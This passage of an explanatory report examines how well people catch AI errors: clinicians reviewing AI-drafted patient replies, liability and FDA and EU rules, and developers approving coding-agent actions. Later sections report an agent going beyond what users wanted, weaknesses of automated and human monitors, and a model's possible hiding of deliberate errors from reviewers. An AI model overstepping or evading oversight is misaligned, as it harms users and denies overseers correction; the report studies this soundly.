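| Miss rate | 67% | 67% | 90% |
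| Risky replies sent | 47 | 24 | 32 |

An assessor who assumed the miss rate stays the same would predict 24 risky replies. If the doctors relax and miss 90%, there would be 32. Patients would still be better off than with the old model, but they would lose about a third of the expected benefit.

A smaller improvement could leave patients worse off. If *e* fell only to 6% and the miss rate rose to 90%, patients would get 54 risky replies per 1,000, seven more than with the old model. With these miss rates, *e* has to fall below about 5.3% for patients to get fewer risky replies than before.

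The 90% is hypothetical, and the evidence for such an effect is indirect. Alberdi and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists' judgments of chest disease shifted with how common the disease was in the set of cases. In another study they cite, mammographers' accuracy on a test with many cancers was only weakly related to their accuracy at work. Based on their own studies and conversations with readers, they suspect that people adjust to how many cancers they expect and how many they expect the software to miss.

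Both cited studies concern how often patients are ill, whereas the example above depends on how often the machine is wrong. In MASAI, only about eight women in 1,000 in the AI arm had a cancer that appeared at screening or before the next round, and the radiologists and the AI still caught four fifths of these cancers. So people can find rare things, at least when finding them is their whole job and a machine flags many of them. A doctor approving mostly good drafts has to find the cases in which the machine's output is misleading.

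Strigini and colleagues suggest that readers might become less attentive as the software improves. But they also point out that fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer and the software misses only some of those cancers, so readers may never see enough misses to notice that it is missing fewer. Their behaviour would then stay the same, and patients would get the full benefit of the better software.

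Alberdi and colleagues' study gives the objection some support, because some of its readers didn't notice that the software's error rate had doubled, and such people might well not notice if it halved. The software had missed about 30% of cancers in an earlier trial with the same readers, and it missed two thirds in the new set. Only ten of the 20 readers answered a questionnaire afterwards, but four of those ten thought that the software had missed the same proportion as before.

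The objection is weaker for draft replies. A doctor who starts from 20 drafts a day at an *e* of 7.1% sees more than one risky draft a day and, if two thirds are missed, recognises about one every two days. That may be often enough to keep the doctor wary and to make a drop in errors noticeable. The doctor might also relax without noticing a drop, because the hospital has announced that the new model is better.

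### Loss of skill

Working with AI may also change how well clinicians perform without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced software to highlight possible polyps during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Once installed, the software was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared only examinations done without it, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

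The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. After it arrived, the rate was 22.4% when they worked without it.

Budzyń and colleagues didn't have a comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so another change over that winter may have caused the drop. The later patients were somewhat younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In an interview with GI & Hepatology News, they said they had seen the drop in several centres and among most of the doctors, and took this as a sign of a real change in behaviour.

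The doctors may have grown used to waiting for the software to point out growths, rather than lost skill in the usual sense, since three months is a short time to forget something practised for decades. If so, they might recover quickly. The missed growths may also have been minor, because the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). But advanced adenomas are too uncommon for 1,443 examinations to settle that.

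A longer study in Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It followed one centre for three years, with the software in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the software arrived got better even in the rooms without it, and the others stayed about the same. The study left out novices, who may be harmed most if they never learn to work unaided.

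*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese results, points out that doctors found significantly more large adenomas in the rooms without the software, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. It suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. The two groups of patients were well matched but not randomly assigned, so the study can't prove that the software was responsible. If it was, the team did better than the doctor alone on the usual measure but worse at finding the growths most likely to kill.

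Loss of skill would also distort the comparison between the team and the clinician alone. Suppose doctors using the software find an adenoma in 25% of patients. The software looks helpful compared with the Polish doctors' later rate of 22.4%, but harmful compared with their earlier rate of 28.4%. A hospital that starts measuring only after its doctors have got used to the AI will see only the first comparison.

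## Who answers for a missed error, and what the rules assume

When a doctor misses a harmful draft and a patient is injured, who is held responsible depends partly on what was assessed. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, the model wrote 71 risky ones and doctors missed about 47 of them. An assessor who looks only at the model's output finds 71 faults in the product, while one who assumes that doctors catch every bad draft calls the product safe, which makes the roughly 47 missed drafts look like the doctors' failures.

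An assessor who gives doctors credit only for the 24 drafts they are known to correct would expect them to miss the other 47. That makes it harder to treat any of those misses as one doctor's lapse, because the developer and the hospital put the tool into use knowing that doctors would miss about two thirds of such drafts.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who work with automated systems can absorb blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When a complex system fails, the nearest operator may take the moral and legal responsibility despite having had little control over it, and this protects the technology at the operator's expense.

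One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later wrote that the accident would have been minor without the human failures, but it also described systemic problems at the plant.

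Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse but objects to treating their mistakes as the whole explanation. Managers had tolerated weeks of trouble from a clogged pipe, and designers had left out a gauge the operators needed. Elish also discusses the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots steered through a computer that moved the aircraft's controls. These accidents show how operators can come to be blamed unfairly, though a few famous cases can't show how often that happens.

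### Why the doctor is the easiest person to sue

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) apply Elish's idea to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*. Just as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine, a doctor who becomes a "liability sink" absorbs the legal liability for an AI's recommendations while having little control over them.

Their example is a system that recommends whether a patient with diabetes should start insulin. The doctor can accept the recommendation or decide otherwise. But the system may be less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and a doctor who knows nothing about its training data can't tell when to distrust it.

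In England, a patient injured by bad advice could try to sue the developer, but would have to prove the software was defective, which is difficult and expensive when nobody can see how it reached its answer. The 1987 product liability law apparently doesn't treat software as a product unless it comes with hardware. The patient could also sue the hospital for failing to train its staff. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence than either, and the doctor's employer will normally pay, but only if the court first finds the doctor at fault.

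Lawton and colleagues base this on legal reasoning, not a count of actual lawsuits. Some doctors expect the same outcome. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* thought that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault.

*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* describes a simple way to divide liability. The developer is liable for a tool that works autonomously, and the clinician is liable for errors made with a tool that only assists, because clinicians can assess the patient for themselves. Under this rule, a developer could avoid liability by adding an approval button. If doctors then caught a third of the errors, they would be liable for the other two thirds. As *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*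 points out, developers who can't be liable for wrong outputs have no incentive to make their systems work better than profit requires.

### Responsibility and control

The usual reply is that professionals should answer for the decisions they control. In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, adopted a policy on AI titled *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. According to Law360, the policy holds doctors responsible for the accuracy of their conclusions, even if they reject the AI's recommendation. A framework from the American Medical Association also leaves doctors responsible for weighing the evidence and deciding what suits each patient.

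There are good reasons for this position. A doctor can question and examine the patient, which a developer can't. A licensing board can discipline a careless doctor, but nobody licenses software companies in the same way. If doctors didn't have to answer for what they approve, they would have less reason to read it.

Lawton and colleagues partly agree. They think clinicians can comfortably accept liability for decisions they understand and have real power over. They suggest that the insulin system could predict each treatment's effect on the patient without recommending one, leaving the doctor and patient to decide together. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much control a reviewer has.

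The doctor who sends the stomach-virus reply has a good deal of control, because the message about the sick child describes textbook signs of ketoacidosis and the doctor can read it along with the draft. The doctor who follows the insulin system's advice for a patient it serves badly may have no such clue.

Most of the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed the error in the ketoacidosis case. Disciplining one of them might be fair, but a replacement would probably have missed it too. A high miss rate could even leave the patient with nobody to sue, because negligence law generally compares a doctor with a reasonably competent one, and the doctor might argue that most colleagues would have missed the same error.

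Blaming the doctor also doesn't by itself reduce the risk. A hospital can hold its doctors responsible for every reply they send and still expect them to miss two thirds of the dangerous drafts. Accountability lowers *m* only if it makes doctors catch more errors, and someone would have to measure whether it does.

Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes, has guidance that relies on human approval. Its adviser Raj Rattan questions that approach in *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?* (2025), warning that treating the clinician as the ultimate safeguard may overestimate human reliability. Medical Protection has an interest in saying so because it defends doctors, but Rattan also thinks clinicians are still essential for now.

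In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) ask when patients can reasonably expect a doctor to use a proven AI tool. After that point, a doctor could be at fault for ignoring the tool's good advice as well as for following its bad advice.

### When review takes software out of regulation

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check a program's advice can help to take the program out of medical device regulation altogether. Congress created this exemption in 2016 in the 21st Century Cures Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets it. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

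1. It doesn't process medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a published guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or recommends options.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them.

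An AI that reads mammograms fails the first criterion for exemption, so it is a device no matter how many radiologists check its work. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients is also a device, but software that gives the same recommendations to a doctor can be exempt if the doctor can review the basis for them.

The exemption gives developers a reason to include a reviewer. Lawton and colleagues describe a similar incentive in Britain, where a product sold as clinical support is cheaper and quicker to bring to market than one sold as a diagnostic tool.

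### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance, and on January 29 it reissued the new version with a small correction. The table compares the 2022 and 2026 versions, using law firms' accounts of the first and the January 29 text of the second.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Discussed under Criterion 3 | Discussed under Criterion 4 |
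| Software for urgent decisions | Generally failed Criterion 3 | Fails Criterion 4 |
| Software that gives one recommendation | Had to offer more than one option | Fails Criterion 3, but the FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met |
| Information for the reviewer | Detailed recommendations | The same recommendations, with more emphasis on usability |

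Lawyers disagree about the first two rows. *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, an article on JD Supra, reports that the FDA removed its discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions, a change that would let more software escape regulation. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* reports instead that the FDA moved automation bias to the fourth criterion, and Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* describes urgency as one factor under that criterion.

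The guidance supports Cooley's account, since it still discusses automation bias, including reviewer omissions. JD Supra's account is accurate only for the third criterion. The guidance is stricter on urgent decisions than Mondaq's summary. One passage lists urgency as something the FDA considers, but under another, software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" doesn't meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the advice.

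National Law Review pointed out that the January 6 version still excluded urgent software under the third criterion in at least one place, perhaps by oversight. On January 29, the FDA deleted a reference to time-critical decisions, though several examples in the corrected text still describe urgent software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4". This hardly matters to a developer, since failing either criterion makes the software a device. An alarm that analyses patients' records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is still a device.

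The new policy on single recommendations is a bigger change. The FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is appropriate. Cooley describes such software as exempt, but under the guidance, software that gives a specific directive still fails the third criterion. National Law Review adds that the FDA doesn't explain how it will decide whether only one option is appropriate.

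In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses far more often when they saw a list of five than when they saw one. That is only one experiment, but it gives no reason to think the older preference for several options was safer.

### What the FDA asks developers to show

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by telling professionals what the software is for, which information it uses, how it works and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out anything missing from the patient's record. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the revised guidance stresses putting the most relevant details first and avoiding information overload.

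All this makes review possible but doesn't show that reviewers catch errors. The clinical studies concern the software's recommendations. Developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to find out whether their product allows independent review. A doctor could pass such a test by understanding where a recommendation came from and still miss a wrong one later. The guidance also isn't binding, and developers may satisfy the criterion in other ways.

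In two of the FDA's examples, whether a program counts as a device depends on what it discloses to the doctor. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and give a doctor a ranked list of approved treatments, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program is exempt because it provides the full studies, identifies those that best match the patient, and shows the drugs' warnings. The depression program does none of this, so it is a device. The FDA gives no miss rate for doctors who use either program.

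In the exempt example, the FDA expects the doctor to have "sufficient time and training" to assess the studies. Clinics don't always provide that time, and even time and training together may not be enough. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had both, but flawed advice still misled them.

Cooley calls the FDA's concern about automation bias controversial, partly because the agency cites only a 2004 aerospace paper to support it. That paper is weak evidence, but the newer medical experiments support the concern, including for unhurried decisions, where the FDA is most willing to rely on the doctor.

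### What Europe requires of developers and hospitals

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many medical products. It divides this duty between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, such as hospitals, which use it.

The current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

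Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the Act's provision on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticise it for making the provider responsible for people's awareness of the bias, when some of the causes, such as how a hospital organises work, are outside the provider's control. They also think a breach would be hard to prove, because somebody has to establish the right decision before showing that a person relied too much on the machine. Establishing the right decision is easier in medicine than in many other fields, since specialists can often agree that a piece of advice was dangerous.

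Making people aware of AI errors is also a weak remedy. Vicente and Matute got mixed results when they tried warning people. A provider could include such a warning, as Article 14 seems to encourage, and leave *m* almost unchanged.

Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act* that Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. Hospitals must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever limit applies. The list of what reviewers need doesn't mention time, though a regulator could treat time as part of the necessary support.

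Neither article explicitly asks for evidence that reviewers catch errors. The Act does require providers to state how accurate their system is and to describe the oversight measures, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, but "accuracy" here refers to the system, not the people who check it. The best argument for requiring more is that Article 14 uses the word "effectively", and a regulator could reasonably decide that people who miss most errors aren't overseeing a system effectively. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias, which could lead to providers having to test whether oversight is effective.

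For one use, Article 14 requires human review rather than just making it possible. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But a similar two-person rule didn't prevent the English-test scandal.

### The postponed dates

Hospitals don't have to meet these high-risk duties yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives delays in preparing the technical standards as one reason for the changes.

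For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring or education, the duties now start on December 2, 2027. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, they now start on August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

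The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. Article 26 still sets a stricter requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems.

By August 2, 2027, the European Commission must specify where medical device law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and it may then limit the overlapping duties. It can limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so providers could end up with fewer duties under the Act while hospitals still have to find competent reviewers.

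*A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate proposal from December 2025 that would move medical devices to a different part of the Act. Very few of the Act's provisions apply directly to products in that part. The May 2026 political agreement on the Omnibus left medical devices in the high-risk regime, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

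### One cancer tool under both sets of rules

The FDA's cancer example fits both regimes if we assume the program uses machine learning to rank the drugs. The International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* says that in Europe, software that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk AI if an outside body must assess it before sale. Dennstädt and colleagues think clinical decision support will probably be high-risk, so the table assumes this program is.

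| | United States | European Union, from August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Not a device | High-risk AI system and medical device |
| What the developer does to support review | Discloses the basis for the ranking | Designs for oversight and enables awareness of automation bias |
| What the hospital must do | Nothing under the FDA guidance | Assigns competent overseers, monitors the system and keeps logs |
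| Evidence that oncologists catch wrong rankings | Not required | Not required by Article 14 or 26 |

The program in the FDA's example uses only the patient's diagnosis and demographic details, such as age. Suppose its top-ranked drug is dangerous for people with heart failure, and the patient has heart failure. The oncologist can see which information the program used and can read the drug's warnings, so review is possible under both regimes. If the oncologist prescribes the drug anyway, both regimes make it easy to attribute the mistake to the oncologist, since the developer had provided the means to avoid it.

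The main difference is that the European program is also subject to device law. A manufacturer that follows ISO 14971 and lists the oncologist's review as a safeguard has to verify that the review works, which could produce the missing evidence. The American program is exempt from device law, partly because the oncologist can review the ranking, so its developer has no such duty under that law. The FDA's principle of testing the doctor and the AI as a team applies to medical devices, so it doesn't cover the exempt program either.

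## Do the clinical findings hold for people who supervise AI agents?

An oncologist who gets a ranked list of drugs from a program still has to write the prescription, whereas an AI agent acts on its own output by editing files, running commands or sending messages. A person either approves each action in advance or reviews the results afterwards. Much of the evidence about these reviewers comes from people who write software with coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

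A developer who uses a coding agent has to check both the code it writes and the actions it takes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that an action's effects may never appear in the code. For instance, a command can delete data, and the finished program may still look fine.

### From the inbox to the terminal

| | Doctor checking draft replies | Developer approving an agent's actions |
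|---|---|---|
| Volume | Perhaps dozens of messages a day | Dozens or hundreds of requests a day |
| Time per decision | A minute or more, if the clinic allows it | Often seconds |
| Expertise | Licensed professional | Anyone from a senior engineer to a beginner |
| Feedback | Late or none | Quick if the program breaks, late or none if data leaks |
| Reversibility | A correction helps only if the patient hasn't acted yet | Saved versions can restore code but can't recall leaked data |
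| What the reviewer must understand | The message, the draft and the patient's record | The command, the files it affects and the systems it can reach |

Permission requests from AI agents arrive at a pace closer to that of drug alerts than of patient messages. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds, and a third of those who answered questions about permission requests said they had become less careful with them over time. This resembles alert fatigue, but a doctor who clicks past a drug alert keeps an order the doctor has already chosen, whereas a developer who clicks past a permission request lets the agent do something the developer may never have considered.

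Developers can often undo what an agent does, which makes late review more useful than in medicine. If they find a bad change before anyone uses the program, they can restore the earlier version. Many developers also run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little damage. In the survey, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, where approving a request quickly may be sensible.

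Judging an AI's work is often harder for developers than for doctors. A doctor can read a whole draft reply and usually knows the medicine, while a developer may have to review changes to many files at once. In a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Some people who use agents have no software training. The clinical experiments mostly tested reviewers who had the training to recognise the error, so the results may underestimate how often these users would miss one.

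### How often people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Earlier that year, the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave a figure of 93%. Neither figure counts actions that users let through without a prompt. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

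People hand over more to AI agents as they gain experience. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%, according to CFA UK. Part of the rise may come from people changing a default setting they never wanted, according to the study's text as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. So experienced users were still supervising, but many had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

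Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a 97% approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are careless. The rate only sets an upper limit on the dangerous actions they stop, which is the 3% of requests they reject. If 10% of requests were dangerous, users would be approving at least 70% of the dangerous ones. If 1% were dangerous, they could be catching all of them or none.

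Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, and takes the contrast with single requests as a sign that people give those requests less thought. That may be right, but a developer can also reject a safe plan because it isn't what they had in mind, so even someone who read everything with equal care would reject plans more often.

As with override rates, an assessor has to know which requests were dangerous. What happens after a bad approval also matters, since a sandbox or a backup may prevent the harm.

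Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't seem much more careful about approving its actions. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did. Only 20% logged or audited the agent's actions, so most would have little to examine if something went wrong.

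Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The developers reported their own habits, and some of the quick approvals may have been for actions in a sandbox. Still, the result gives hospitals and software companies little reason to expect much from warnings, which also had mixed results in Vicente and Matute's experiments.

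### Tests with known bad actions

Anthropic has measured a miss rate directly. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They stopped the command 13.6% of the time, so *m* was about 86%, higher than in most of the clinical experiments.

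The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like the decline clinicians describe with alerts, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it timed the dangerous command at random. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The test had only one bad command per session, which made it more realistic than experiments in which a quarter or half of the advice is wrong. The bad commands were also meant to be obvious. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so *m* could be lower among developers protecting their own work. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so *i* is unknown.

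The company published these results to explain why it was replacing most of the prompts with "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks each action and blocks the risky ones. That model stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Anthropic called the change arguably a step backwards for anyone who had carefully reviewed every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

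Anthropic's figures also give a rough estimate of how much a person adds to the automated check. The check let 116 of the 1,053 commands through, and the testers had stopped only six of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that the check blocked. People and software tended to miss the same commands, much as radiologists and their software tended to miss the same cancers, so multiplying the two miss rates would slightly overestimate the protection from using both. People who saw only a few requests a day might be more alert than these testers, but nobody has tested them in that role.

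*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found a lower miss rate among people with no professional background in software. The 113 participants supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately let through 40% of the seven, and automated review let through about 46%, so automated review had no clear advantage in this study.

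A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They saw about 11 approval requests instead of 18, yet about 60% of the actions they hadn't asked for went ahead, mostly because participants had chosen "ask" and then said yes. Yan compared three complete designs, so the experiment can't show why fewer interruptions didn't make participants stricter.

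Going beyond a request isn't always harmful, and a participant might have welcomed the extra help. Yan's 40% and Anthropic's 86% therefore measure different kinds of miss. Both experiments support the general clinical finding that reviewers let many bad outputs through, but neither the experiments nor the clinical studies provide a miss rate that an assessor could apply to agents in general.

### Capability and safeguards in developers' risk assessments

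Developers of the most advanced models also assess whether an agent is able to cause a catastrophe, whether it would try, and whether something would stop it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, addresses these questions separately. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend) is unlikely to be severe, and that catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment is likely to be mitigated.

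Human review should be counted as a safeguard. Anthropic lists reviews of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, alongside sandboxes and automated classifiers as measures that can block an action.

An invented example shows why it matters which of these claims keeps the estimate low. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model attempts something catastrophic, a 2% chance that such an attempt would succeed if nothing stopped it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail to stop an attempt that would otherwise succeed. The risk is then 0.01%, and an assessor could be badly wrong about the human reviewers and still be right that it is low. If a more capable model raises the 2% to 80%, the risk becomes 0.4%. Bringing it back to 0.01% would require safeguards that fail only 1.25% of the time.

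METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, came to a similar view of Anthropic's actual report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

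This is close to the third view, since METR accepted the conclusion without relying much on the safeguards. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, though it removed nothing.

The argument that risk is low because models have limited capabilities holds only while those limits remain. A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers AI that automates AI research. It also found that catastrophic risk was low, but added that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. As models pass such thresholds, the risk estimate will depend more on safeguards, and somebody will have to measure how often those safeguards fail.

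Anthropic's report also shows the risk of crediting a safeguard without checking that it is running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. Their miss rate in those chats was therefore 100%, regardless of how they performed in tests.

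The clinical evidence is least useful for assessing the risk from misalignment. Models that draft replies to patients make mistakes by accident, and experimenters can imitate those mistakes. A model trying to avoid notice would produce errors that its particular reviewers find hard to see, so a miss rate measured on accidental errors would probably understate how often reviewers miss deliberate ones.

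### When the person is a possible attacker

So far the person in the system has been there to prevent harm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, are concerned with people who want to cause it. They argue that safety tests should measure harmful capability uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do with ordinary tools such as a search engine. Their main measure is a ratio:

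uplift = performance of people with the AI ÷ performance of people without it

They recommend testing people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI, the same three conditions needed to judge a clinical team. Asking volunteers to carry out an attack would be unethical, so the volunteers would do a safe task that resembles the dangerous one. Researchers would have to show that results on the safe task predict results on the dangerous one.

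Suppose that 4% of novices complete such a task with a search engine, the model alone completes it in 6% of attempts, and 12% of novices succeed with the model's help. The uplift is 12% divided by 4%, or 3. An assessor who tested only the model would have reported 6%, half the rate for novices using it, so the model's output alone is not a worst case here. Correcting a model's mistakes lowers the risk when a doctor does it in a clinic but raises it when an attacker does.

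If nobody in the unassisted group succeeds, the uplift ratio is infinite as soon as one assisted person does. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny, but in a small study a single success could be luck. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% also gives the same ratio as a rise from 10% to 50%, so an assessor needs the two rates as well.

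They also want larger studies than usual, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. A study should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety (their example is fivefold). Such trials can take months, so they suggest using benchmark scores to predict the uplift from minor new versions, and running human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift is worrying.

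An assessor who includes a human reviewer has to specify who that reviewer is. A company's code reviewer may stop an agent's dangerous change, so the assessor should lower the risk estimate according to the share of such changes that reviewers catch in tests. An attacker running the same agent may also have to approve each action, but will approve the harmful ones on purpose. The assessor should therefore not lower the risk estimate for that use because of the approval step, however well it works with honest users.

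## How to test human review as it is practised

An assessor can lower a risk estimate to account for human review only by the share of errors that reviewers catch in tests. This applies both to developers approving commands and to doctors approving replies. A test has to measure *e*, *m* and *i* for the same model, reviewers and working conditions. Few organisations record enough data to calculate any of the three.

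### What to record

For each case, a tester can record the reviewer's first judgement, the model's output and the reviewer's final decision. The reviewer makes the first judgement before seeing the output. Somebody independent also has to establish the right answer.

Suppose a clinic does this for 200 patient messages. A doctor reads each message and notes what the patient should do, then sees the model's draft and sends a reply. Experts later find that the doctor's first judgement was wrong in 56 cases and the draft was wrong in 40. Assume every wrong reply would be harmful.

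| Model's draft | Doctor's first judgement | Cases | Final reply right | Final reply wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 118 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 26 | 14 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 14 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 2 | 14 |
| All | | 200 | 160 | 40 |

After seeing the drafts, the doctors went from wrong to right in 28 cases and from right to wrong in 12. Their error rate fell from 28% to 20%, which a hospital could fairly call a success.

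The same table gives *m* and *i*. The draft was wrong in 40 cases and the final reply was still wrong in 24 of them, so *m* is 60%. The draft was right in 160 cases, and the doctors sent a wrong reply in 16 of those, so *i* is 10%. Although the doctors were safer with the model than without it, they sent 40 wrong replies in total, the same number as if every draft had been sent without review.

In 10 of the 24 misses, the doctor's first judgement was right, but the doctor changed it after the draft appeared. In the other 14, the first judgement was already wrong, so training people to resist automation bias would do little for those cases.

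But asking doctors for a first judgement changes how they work. Epic's inbox shows the draft along with the message, and a doctor who has to commit to a view before seeing the draft may check it more carefully than usual. A clinic could therefore ask for first judgements in only a small random share of cases. It can calculate *m* and *i* without them, from the draft, the final reply and the right answer.

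Experts may disagree about the right answer. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists often disagreed about which of an AI auditor's flags mattered. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on whose opinion counted as correct. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest that experts settle disagreements about questions with a definite answer, such as whether a medical note preserves an instruction to seek emergency care. For questions on which experts can reasonably differ, such as whether a note is complete enough, they suggest reporting the range of opinions. A tester who wants a dependable *m* should start with the clear-cut errors.

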